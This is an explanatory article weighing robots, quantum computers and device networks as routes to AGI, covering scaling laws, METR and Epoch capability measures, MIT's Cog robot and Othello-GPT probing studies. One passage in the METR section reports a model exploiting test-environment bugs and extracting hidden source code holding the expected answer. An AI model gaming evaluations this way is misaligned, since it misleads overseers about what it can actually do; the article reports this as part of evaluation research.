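# Robots, quantum computers and networked devices as routes to artificial general intelligence: the arguments and the evidence

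## What counts as a route to general intelligence, and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on how close the match has to be and whether the tasks include physical work. In September 2026, at the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reported that the model had a near-perfect headline score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments, and that the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 said such a score does not prove AGI.

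Most leading developers expect AGI, if it comes, to come from large language models and their successors. A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text, often along with images and sound, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since late 2024 this further training has relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Models of this kind, called reasoning models, work through intermediate steps before they answer.

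The confidence behind this route rests largely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as data, model size or computation grows. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one of the best known:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. The exponents were about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, so a developer needs roughly eight times as many parameters to halve the size term and roughly twelve times as much text to halve the data term. The gains are predictable but expensive, and the formula covers only error in predicting text. It does not specify which abilities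 appear at which error, so the claim that lowering L will lead to general intelligence is an extrapolation from experience. Advocates of other routes usually start from that gap, or from the worry that training text or the computing budget will run out.

Embodied AI senses and acts through a body, usually a robot or vehicle, sometimes a simulated one. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that China backs it both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. A robot's cameras and joint sensors send readings to a controller, which picks a movement for the motors to carry out. The sensors then take new readings of the slightly changed surroundings, and the loop repeats. In many recent robots the controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. People who see embodied AI as a route to AGI hope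 that systems will learn by acting and observing the results what they learn poorly from text, such as friction, weight and the link between a word and the thing it stands for (grounding). *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) sets out five levels, from a robot that does one task reliably to one that does any task without human help, and places the systems of 2025 between levels one and two. Those systems handled new surroundings fairly well but new kinds of task poorly.

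A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1, while the state of a qubit is a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, called a superposition, in which a and b are complex numbers (amplitudes) with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² or 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the superposition. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, about a quadrillion for fifty qubits, but measuring fifty qubits yields only fifty bits. The popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once comes from the number of amplitudes and ignores this limit on what can be read out. A quantum algorithm helps only where its steps make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and researchers know how to arrange that for a limited set of problems. Errors are also frequent in physical qubits, so engineers spread the information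 of one logical qubit over many physical ones.

The Internet of Things consists of everyday and industrial devices, such as thermostats, electricity meters, cars and vibration sensors on factory pumps, that have sensors or motors and exchange data over networks. Typically, a sensor takes a reading and a small processor sends it through a gateway to a server, where software combines it with other readings and may send a command back to a valve or motor. Some people who see the Internet of Things as a route to AGI want its stream of data about the physical world, while others imagine the network itself as a distributed mind. Still others want to use its processors for decentralised training, in which computers in many places train one model over ordinary internet links.

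### Necessity, speed and contribution

Arguments for these technologies tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

A necessity claim holds that nobody can reach AGI without the technology. A single system that met an agreed definition of AGI and was built without the technology would refute it. The claim also weakens each time a system without the technology acquires an ability that supposedly required it. Support is harder to find. It could come from a sound argument that conventional computers cannot do something that minds do, or from a lasting plateau, in which more text and computation stop improving performance on some class of tasks while systems with the technology progress beyond that level. Current failures of language models are weak support, because they do not show whether the missing ability is impossible or will just come later.

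A speed claim holds that the technology would bring AGI sooner than otherwise. The evidence has to compare methods at equal cost. For example, the claim is stronger if spending a given sum on robot data improves general ability more than spending it on ordinary training, and weaker if it does not. The technology must also arrive early enough. A machine that cut training costs a thousandfold in 2045 would not bring AGI sooner if ordinary methods had already produced it in 2035.

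A contribution claim is only that the technology helps with part of the work, such as by supplying data or computation. Researchers can test it by removing the technology and measuring how much worse the system performs. Many technologies would pass this test, including cooling systems for data centres, so passing is very little evidence that a technology is necessary for general intelligence or would bring it sooner. Much of the public case for robots and quantum computers relies on results that show a contribution, reported under headlines that claim necessity.

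### What the definitions decide

Whether AGI requires a robot body depends partly on how AGI is defined. Wang and Sun write that researchers widely regard embodied AI either as an essential pathway to AGI or as part of its definition. The pathway view is a claim about how minds develop, and a disembodied AGI would refute it. The definitional view cannot be refuted this way, because it excludes any system without a body by stipulation. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind held that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a precondition for AGI. On their definition, robots are a route to AGI only if what a system learns from them contributes to general intelligence.

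Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus set different standards for general AI, and only the more demanding one includes a robotic task. That question is Anthony (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A Manifold market of the same title copies its criteria, which begin by requiring a single unified software system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges trying to unmask it can send text, images and audio. The Metaculus question also requires the system to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware, to average 90% on a broad examination of expert knowledge with at least 75% in every subject, and to solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The companion question on "weakly general AI" asks for an easier Turing test, 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to,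 a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance test), and the exploration of every room in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

On 26 July 2026 Metaculus's question list showed a median of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The four-year gap can't be attributed to the robot requirement alone, because the questions differ in every other criterion too, and some forecasters may think the two-hour adversarial conversation is the harder obstacle. The questions drew about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, who may not be the same people. The difference between the two medians is also not the same as the median delay that forecasters expect, particularly when the distributions are this lopsided. In October 2025 Anthony's question had a median of June 2033 and a displayed range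 from October 2028 to June 2045. To isolate the effect of the robot requirement, Metaculus would have to run the more demanding question again without the model car.

Language models might meet even the model-car requirement. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Simulated tasks are much easier than physical ones. Still, a definition of general intelligence can require robot skill without requiring that the intelligence be learned through a robot.

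The median for the demanding question has also been rather stable. A 15 March 2026 copy of the page on Longterm Wiki lists it as September 2032, a month earlier than the July figure.

### The route that any alternative has to beat

A speed claim needs a baseline, and the two most cited measures of the language-model route are METR's time horizon and Epoch's capabilities index.

METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by its staff, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI agent several times on the same tasks and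 fits a logistic curve, which in essence is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon. At t = h the chance is one half. The figure measures difficulty and not endurance, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Nor is it a promise about each task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was erratic on the rest.

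By May 2026 the models had become too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to a press report relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but its doubling time is close to the four months on the earlier chart. At 3.6 months per doubling, task length grows about tenfold in a year.

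Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a broader measure. Its index, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines nearly 40 benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In data of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A straight line through the earlier reasoning models' scores gives 165.3 for its launch date, so its score was almost exactly on trend. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen somewhat faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты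 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

Both measures overstate the models' general ability in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers and reinforcement learning works best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on the new METR tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and in one case extracted hidden source code that detailed the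 expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such attempts.

Ordinary work provides further evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. That puts the agents' 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, at perhaps two or three hours, far below a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses an 80% success rate and finds horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and broken tools. METR's chart gave Claude Mythos Preview four hours at the same success rate. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new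 to a project, and an insider may be several times faster. Researchers also change which tasks they give agents as the agents improve, which makes any trend in the company data harder to interpret. But Naam's main point seems right that a benchmark horizon is no guide to how long a model can be left alone with real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

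Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals like those of the Celsius scale, where every degree is the same difference in temperature. If so, gaining 14 points a year rather than 6 does not mean that ability grows more than twice as fast. A rival system can still take the same tests, which is all that a speed claim requires. But the measures can't show how much of the distance to AGI remains, and neither includes a reliable test of physical work.

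### What the experts doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. The report included a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The respondents were volunteers, so the figure is a poor estimate of opinion across the field.

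Whether later results support their doubt depends on what they meant by "current approaches". If they meant larger networks and more text, the doubt looks reasonable, because the relevant trend is Epoch's slower line of 6 points a year, on which the last model to set a record was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. If they meant language models with whatever training developers add, the doubt looks weaker, because the best score on the index has risen from about 145 at the end of March 2025 to 166, though the results on judgment are still consistent with it. Either way, the large majority's doubt about scaling does not show that they favoured robots or quantum computers. The addition that made the difference was a training method that ran on the same kind of chips.

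### What the forecasting models leave out

Quantitative forecasts of AGI mostly track computation and research effort. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation is needed to train a transformative system, partly by comparison with the brain, and then projects the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and the willingness to spend. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, builds on METR's horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's model combines the horizon trend with computing power for training and experiments, the labour of human and AI researchers, and the quality of their research judgment. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version by one of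 its researchers that uses computation, labour and the share of research that AI has automated.

None of these models has a separate input for robots, quantum computers or networks of devices. This is only weak evidence against those technologies, because modellers use quantities that have been measured over time. The AI Futures Project and METR also leave out robots because they forecast the automation of AI research, which people already do at computers. A quantum computer could still affect the forecasts through the price of computation, and robot data or better use of scattered processors could affect them through efficiency.

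One rough way to judge a claimed speedup is to compare it with ordinary software progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. A new technology that gave a developer a one-time tenfold cut would therefore equal about 15 months of that progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic put recent progress there at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. If software efficiency sped up in proportion, the same tenfold cut would equal less than eight months of progress. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

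## The Cog robot at MIT, an early attempt to reach human-level intelligence through a body

In 1993 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began building Cog, a robot with a head, a torso and two arms, hoping it would learn to think much as an infant does, by handling objects and interacting with people. The project rested on the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that human-level intelligence develops only through a body's interaction with its surroundings. The group's leader, Rodney Brooks, had spent the previous years working on insect-like robots. According to Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, he came back from a sabbatical saying he had one big project left in him, an android inspired by Commander Data of *Star Trek*.

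### Why a body might matter

Brooks was reacting against classical AI, which treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols. A perception system would describe the scene in symbols such as "box", "banana" and "above", and a reasoning program would work on that description without using the symbols' meanings. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) objected that no single description suits every task. Working out how a monkey can climb a box to reach some bananas requires their position, while choosing which bananas to eat requires knowing whether they are rotten. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he added that researchers who wrote such descriptions by hand had already done the hard part themselves. He compared them to engineers of the 1890s who spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747 and then go home to copy the seats and windows.

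The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a related worry its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary would never reach a meaning, because each entry leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to something other than symbols. He proposed that the senses supply images, learned detectors pick out the features that sort those images into categories, and basic words name the categories. A learner who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way can understand "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". This weakens any claim that a body is necessary, because the learner can acquire much of a vocabulary from words alone. Harnad's argument also mainly supports the need for a link to the senses, and a further argument is needed to show that the learner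 must move.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that programmers could fairly easily get computers to play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but could hardly give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that sensing and moving feel effortless to people because evolution has highly refined the brain's machinery for them, while abstract reasoning is a recent and thin addition.

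Brooks used evolutionary history to argue for building movement and perception first. By his dating, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive. Even counting only from the first fish, over 99% of the time to the present passed before people arrived. But elapsed time is a poor measure of difficulty. Evolution has no goal of producing reasoning, and a trait may appear late because it was rarely useful earlier.

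Brooks considered the rival interpretation that symbols were the key invention and researchers could skip straight to them. He replied that robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots whose control was tied closely to their sensors. That was a reasonable point about robots in 1990, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that don't have to move through the physical world.

### Control in layers

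Brooks's method of control, the subsumption architecture, builds behaviour in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and works without the layers above it. The first robot to use it, Allen, had sonar range finders and odometry to track its own travel.

Allen's lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which fell with the square of the distance. Up to a constant, the total push was

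F = −Σ uᵢ/dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th echo and uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing towards it. If F was large enough, the robot moved in its direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot whenever something was right in front of it as it drove forward. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurried away.

The second layer made the robot wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random heading, added it to the avoidance force F and sent the sum to the motors in place of the first layer's output. The third layer used the sonar to find distant places and steered the robot toward them. It replaced the random heading with its own, which was still added to F.

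Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a corridor and a person two metres away steps to within half a metre. The push from the person's echo grows sixteenfold and the robot swerves. No part of the program contains a plan for meeting people, and the third layer has no information about the person. It detects through odometry that the robot has left its course and sends a correction.

The wiring gives higher layers priority over lower ones. A message from a higher layer blocks and replaces the lower layer's message for two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots. When the higher layer stops sending, control returns to the layer below. Engineers could therefore debug one layer, leave it alone and add another on top.

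Brooks summed up the philosophy as "the world is its own best model", and a later robot, Herbert, shows what he meant. Herbert wandered through offices and took empty drinks cans from desks. The program that located cans sent no message to the arm. It only drove the robot until the arm faced the can, and the arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand the robot a can.

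These successes took very little computation, but Brooks admitted that he did not yet know how to make more than about a dozen such behaviours cooperate, or how to automate their construction. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, Müller (2007) argued that the approach was distinctive for its lack of central control, since the robots held about as much representation as traditional AI did. Müller considered the approach promising for intelligent agents but not for conscious ones, and therefore not for human-like AI.

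### Kittens and active movement

The insect-like robots had most of their behaviour built in, but a robot that develops like a child has to learn. People who think it must learn by moving often cite an experiment published in 1963 by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised pairs of kittens in darkness until the kittens were old enough to walk well. Held and Hein then put each pair in a lit drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness, and a system of bars passed its movements on to a small gondola carrying the other, so both received much the same visual stimulation but only one produced it by walking.

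The active kittens soon put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a glass sheet over an apparent drop. The passive kittens did none of these things at first, but performed normally after a couple of days of moving freely in a lighted room.

The experiment is good evidence that kittens need practice linking their own movements to what they see before they can guide those movements by sight. It doesn't show that a machine needs a body to become intelligent. Both kittens had bodies, and the passive one lacked a specific movement skill. Held and Hein did not test reasoning. The passive kitten may also have stopped paying attention to a view that its actions never changed. Machines also differ from kittens because an engineer can measure how a camera's image shifts as a robot moves and write the result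 into the program.

### Building Cog

In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) proposed a robot that would learn to "think" by building on bodily experience to perform increasingly abstract tasks. They drew on linguists and philosophers who argue that abstract language is full of bodily metaphor, as when people "confront" a fact. They also cited cases of brain injury. One patient, shown a picture of a dolphin, could talk about its habitat, trainability and role in the US military, but when asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird. Brooks and Stein took such cases as evidence that the brain stores knowledge according to the sense through which it came. Human brains may well work this way, but that leaves open whether other designs could reach human-level intelligence.

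In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998) widened the hypothesis, attributing human intelligence to gradual development, social interaction, a body coupled to the world, and the combination of several senses. The team gave Cog a human shape to encourage social interaction, because they expected people to talk to such a robot, look it in the eye and teach it, as they do with infants.

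Cog approximated a person from the waist up. It had 21 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints could move. *The cog project* (1999) lists its senses as sight, hearing, balance, touch and limb position. Each eye combined a wide-angle camera with a narrow-angle one for detail. Springs in the arms made them yield on contact, so people could touch them safely. Cog had no legs because the engineering would have taken all the team's time.

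The first design for Cog's brain could link up to 256 small processors, each running at 16 MHz with one megabyte of working memory. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second. Even if each of Cog's processors had completed one calculation per clock tick, which such chips could not do, all 256 together would have reached only about 1/2,400 of that speed. As planned, the team upgraded the computers as better ones came out.

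Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, thought the team should build Cog as a simulation because he considered robotics a software problem. Brooks and colleagues argued that a real robot needs less computation, because a simulation has to compute gravity, friction and human behaviour. A real robot does avoid that computation, but it also breaks down and can't learn faster than real time.

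### What Cog learned

Cog learned to make saccades, the quick eye movements that bring an object to the centre of view. *MIT team is building a humanoid robot* (MIT News, 1998) reported that Cog relearned the skill with the same software after the team gave it a new head with different mechanics. It used sight to learn where sounds came from, and it could find faces and copy a person's nods. Its arms could turn a crank and play with a Slinky spring toy without a central controller. A simple oscillator drove each joint and adjusted its rhythm to the forces it sensed there, so the forces passing through the toy synchronised the two arms.

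The result closest to the team's theory was Cog learning to point. Cog had already learned a map from positions in its camera image to eye movements. The team reused that map to train the arm to reach towards a target, which made reaching easier to learn. The developmental approach predicts this kind of step, in which each skill prepares the way for the next. But getting from eye movements to language would take a long chain of such steps, and the graduate student Brian Scassellati told MIT News that it was "not clear what other tasks will be made easier" by reaching.

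In *Grounding vision through experimental manipulation* (2003), Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had Cog poke at objects on a table. The robot used the sudden motion to tell which parts of the image belonged to the same object, and over many pokes it learned which way a toy car or a bottle tends to roll. This supports the claim that a body can contribute to intelligence, since acting produced information that a still picture would not have contained.

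The development plan in the 1993 proposal ran to September 1997 and included general object recognition, "proto language", symbolic thought and imagination. Cog never learned to hold a conversation or to reason about anything beyond its immediate surroundings. The 1998 paper still listed as open questions how a system could use old skills in new contexts and how a collection of subsystems with conflicting goals could act coherently. The second question is close to the one Brooks left open in 1990.

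Development of Cog had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. The work may not have ended because of any one decision. Brooks had been running the whole Artificial Intelligence Laboratory since 1997, and the graduate students who built Cog had moved on. Cynthia Breazeal joined the MIT faculty, Scassellati went to Yale, and others went to software companies. Breazeal and Scassellati continued the social side of the project in what became the field of social robotics.

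### What Cog's end proves

Cog's failure to reach human-level intelligence is weak evidence about whether such intelligence needs a body. The hypothesis predicts success only for a system with enough computation, a capable learning method and a long history of interaction, and Cog had none of these on a scale close to a human's. The learning method mattered most. Brooks and Stein considered neural networks but rejected them for a project of this scope because they thought the gap between computation and neuroscience was still too large. That was a sensible judgment in 1993, but it excluded the technique behind nearly all later progress in language and robot control.

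Cog is evidence against the more practical claim, made by Brooks and colleagues, that a body, development and social contact make human-like intelligence easier to build. A decade of work by a strong group produced only some of the skills that a baby has in its first year. At least with the tools of the 1990s, this approach was not a shortcut. The claim that a body is necessary needs a different test, which is how far systems without bodies can get.

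The team described its ambitions differently to different audiences. Brooks told Times Higher Education, in *He saw that it was good*, "We're building a human being", but in the proposal, the team expected to "scratch the surface" of a few problems and to gain more from the attempt than from the robot. In 1998 Brooks said that a robot like Commander Data probably wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. *Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal, Brooks and colleagues, later described Cog as a tool for exploring theories of human intelligence, and by that standard it did reasonably well.

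Brooks has since become a prominent critic of humanoid robots. In 2024, after almost five decades in robotics, he concluded that people judge what a robot can do by its appearance, and that a human shape leads them to expect a great deal (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (The Star, December 2025) reported that he believes Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for humanoids is doomed to fail, partly because robots reproduce human touch and dexterity poorly. This view is compatible with believing that intelligence needs a body, since both rest on the idea that sensing and moving are the hard part.

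## What language models have learned without a body

Language models have no body, but they have the computing power and the capable learning method that Cog lacked, so they are a much more direct test of whether general intelligence needs a body. Any ability they acquire is one a learner can have without moving through the world.

### Two recent forms of the claim

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, call embodied AI "the necessary next step" towards general intelligence. They argue that a language model learns from a fixed collection of data and then stops learning, so it can't look for information it lacks or revise its beliefs through experience. In their view, such models produce plausible falsehoods because nothing in this process makes them care about the truth, whereas an agent that had to maintain itself in a changing world would learn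 the value of true beliefs. They add that only an embodied agent can learn affordances, the actions an object makes possible for a particular creature, such as sitting on a chair.

Paolo and colleagues also cite Held and Hein's kittens and the fact that every known intelligence has a body. Neither is strong evidence that intelligence requires one. The kitten experiment tested visually guided movement, not reasoning. Every known intelligence before computers was also made of living cells, so intelligence need not require every feature that animals share.

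The argument about caring for the truth is more interesting, but it isn't an argument for robots in particular. Paolo and colleagues count anything as embodied if it perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from it, and one of their examples is a router that adapts to the traffic on its network. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, because recommendation systems learn from how their users behave. A personal assistant that kept learning from its user would also be a kind of embodied agent. On this definition, the claim that embodiment is necessary means that continuous learning from interaction is necessary, and software can do that. Developers have since moved toward this with reinforcement learning, although a model's parameters usually stay fixed after release.

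Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, make a similar claim about physical machines. They call real-world interaction essential for getting from narrow AI to AGI. Their examples include a cleaning robot that learns where dirt builds up and a rescue robot that adjusts to the terrain. These examples show that interaction helps machines that have to move around, which is a weaker claim than that AGI requires it.

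*AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a June 2025 essay in The Gradient by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that a true AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot or prepare food, and that nobody can fully reduce such problems to manipulating symbols. This definition rules out any purely disembodied system. Spiegel also makes the empirical claim that language models probably have no model of the world and have instead memorised very abstract rules about how symbols follow one another.

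Spiegel's example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". People reject it because they know how big fridges and apples are. Spiegel points out that a system could also reject it by learning a special grammatical rule for those two nouns, and with enough text could learn a rule for every such case. But ten thousand nouns form about 100 million ordered pairs, while a network that stored a rough size for each noun could answer most of the same questions with ten thousand numbers. Spiegel writes that if a network can predict text with something easier to learn than a world model, it probably will. In this case the crude world model looks easier to learn than the rules.

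Spiegel also doubts that developers can reach AGI by joining separate modules for text, images and movement, because a concept's meaning would be scattered across them. He proposes one perception system for both text and images, and one action system for both writing and movement. His criticism of modules is reasonable for some models, but a perception system that handles both text and images doesn't require a robot.

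### Reading a board from a list of moves

Researchers can partly check what a network has learned by looking inside it. The best-known example is the Othello experiment in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change colour several times in a game.

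Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network, now usually called Othello-GPT, on lists of the squares played in games of Othello. They did not give it the rules or any depiction of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and there were far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier that they trained on the network's internal activity. They ran the network on a game, paused after some move and recorded the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, h. They also knew what the real board looked like at that moment. For each square, a linear probe estimates the chance of each state c (black, white or empty) as

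p(c) = exp(w_c · h) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h)

where w_c is a list of weights that the probe learns for that state, and the sum runs over all three states. If the probe does well on games that it did not train on, h contains information about the square that a weighted sum can extract.

Linear probes did poorly at first, while nonlinear ones, which have an extra layer of processing, recovered the board. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda showed that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong property, a disc's colour. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), so a disc that stays black switches between the two every turn. To recover its colour, a probe would have to output "black" if the disc is mine on black's turn or theirs on white's turn, and no single weighted sum can compute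 this rule. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "theirs" instead are close to perfectly accurate.

High accuracy alone can mislead, because the moves already give away much of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much. A predictor that used only who had placed each disc, and ignored every change of colour, got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got 74%, which is worse than ignoring the flips. Garg expresses such results as the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

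U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the simple predictor's accuracy, and the ceiling is 1 because the moves fully determine the board. For the black-and-white probe, U is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.30. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 99% accurate against a floor of 81%, which is 92% of the possible improvement when calculated from the unrounded figures. The network therefore represents the effect of the flips. Garg's paper is a single-author preprint, but its correction makes the Othello result more convincing because it removes the part that a trivial method could explain.

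A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To check whether the network uses it, researchers change the internal activity so that it represents a different board and see whether the predicted moves change to match. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a student research report, found that simple edits along the directions learned by linear probes worked almost perfectly, and the model then predicted only moves legal on the edited board. This is the best evidence that the internal board has a causal role. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on the game and found accuracy of up to 99% and very similar board features across them. They concluded that the models had learned the layout of the board.

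The first of Spiegel's two objections is that the network may compute the board by rules of thumb that happen to fit its training games. He cites a rule that other researchers found in Othello-GPT, under which square B4 is empty if the token for B4 has not appeared before the one for A4. This rule doesn't hold in every possible game. The researchers found many such rules, each covering a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the network had learned a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not exclude a single compact algorithm alongside them.

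The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. The probes and edits concern whether the network has an internal board, while the rules of thumb concern how it works out what is on that board. Both findings can be true, since a person who tracks a game with a few unreliable shortcuts still has a picture of the position. The difference matters in strange games, where shortcuts should fail but a general method should still work. Othello-GPT has a world model if the term means a state that the network keeps up to date and uses. The evidence is much weaker if the term means a full grasp of the rules that would hold in any game.

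Spiegel's other objection is more relevant here. Othello is a game of symbols, and the list of moves contains everything needed to reconstruct the board. No one has shown that text contains enough to reconstruct the physical world, and sweeping a floor depends on things that people rarely write down. This objection seems right, because the experiment shows only that a network can recover a hidden state from sequences that contain enough information about it. It doesn't test whether text contains enough information about weight or friction.

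Text contains a good deal of information about geography. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama 2, a language model from Meta, represents the coordinates of places. They used probes, which are simple models trained to predict the coordinates from the language model's internal activations. Garg rechecked the claim against a baseline that used only the spelling of place names. Spelling explained 61% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, and the probes achieved 63% to 77% of the possible improvement over that. For places within New York City, the probes did little or no better than spelling. The model had therefore learned a rough map of the world from text, but there is no good evidence that it had learned a street-level one.

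### Learning by acting in a puzzle

Predicting recorded moves is passive, and Paolo and colleagues care most about learning through action. The puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 requires something close to that without a body, because the system has to work out how each unfamiliar environment behaves by trying things. GPT-6 Astra had a near-perfect headline score on it.

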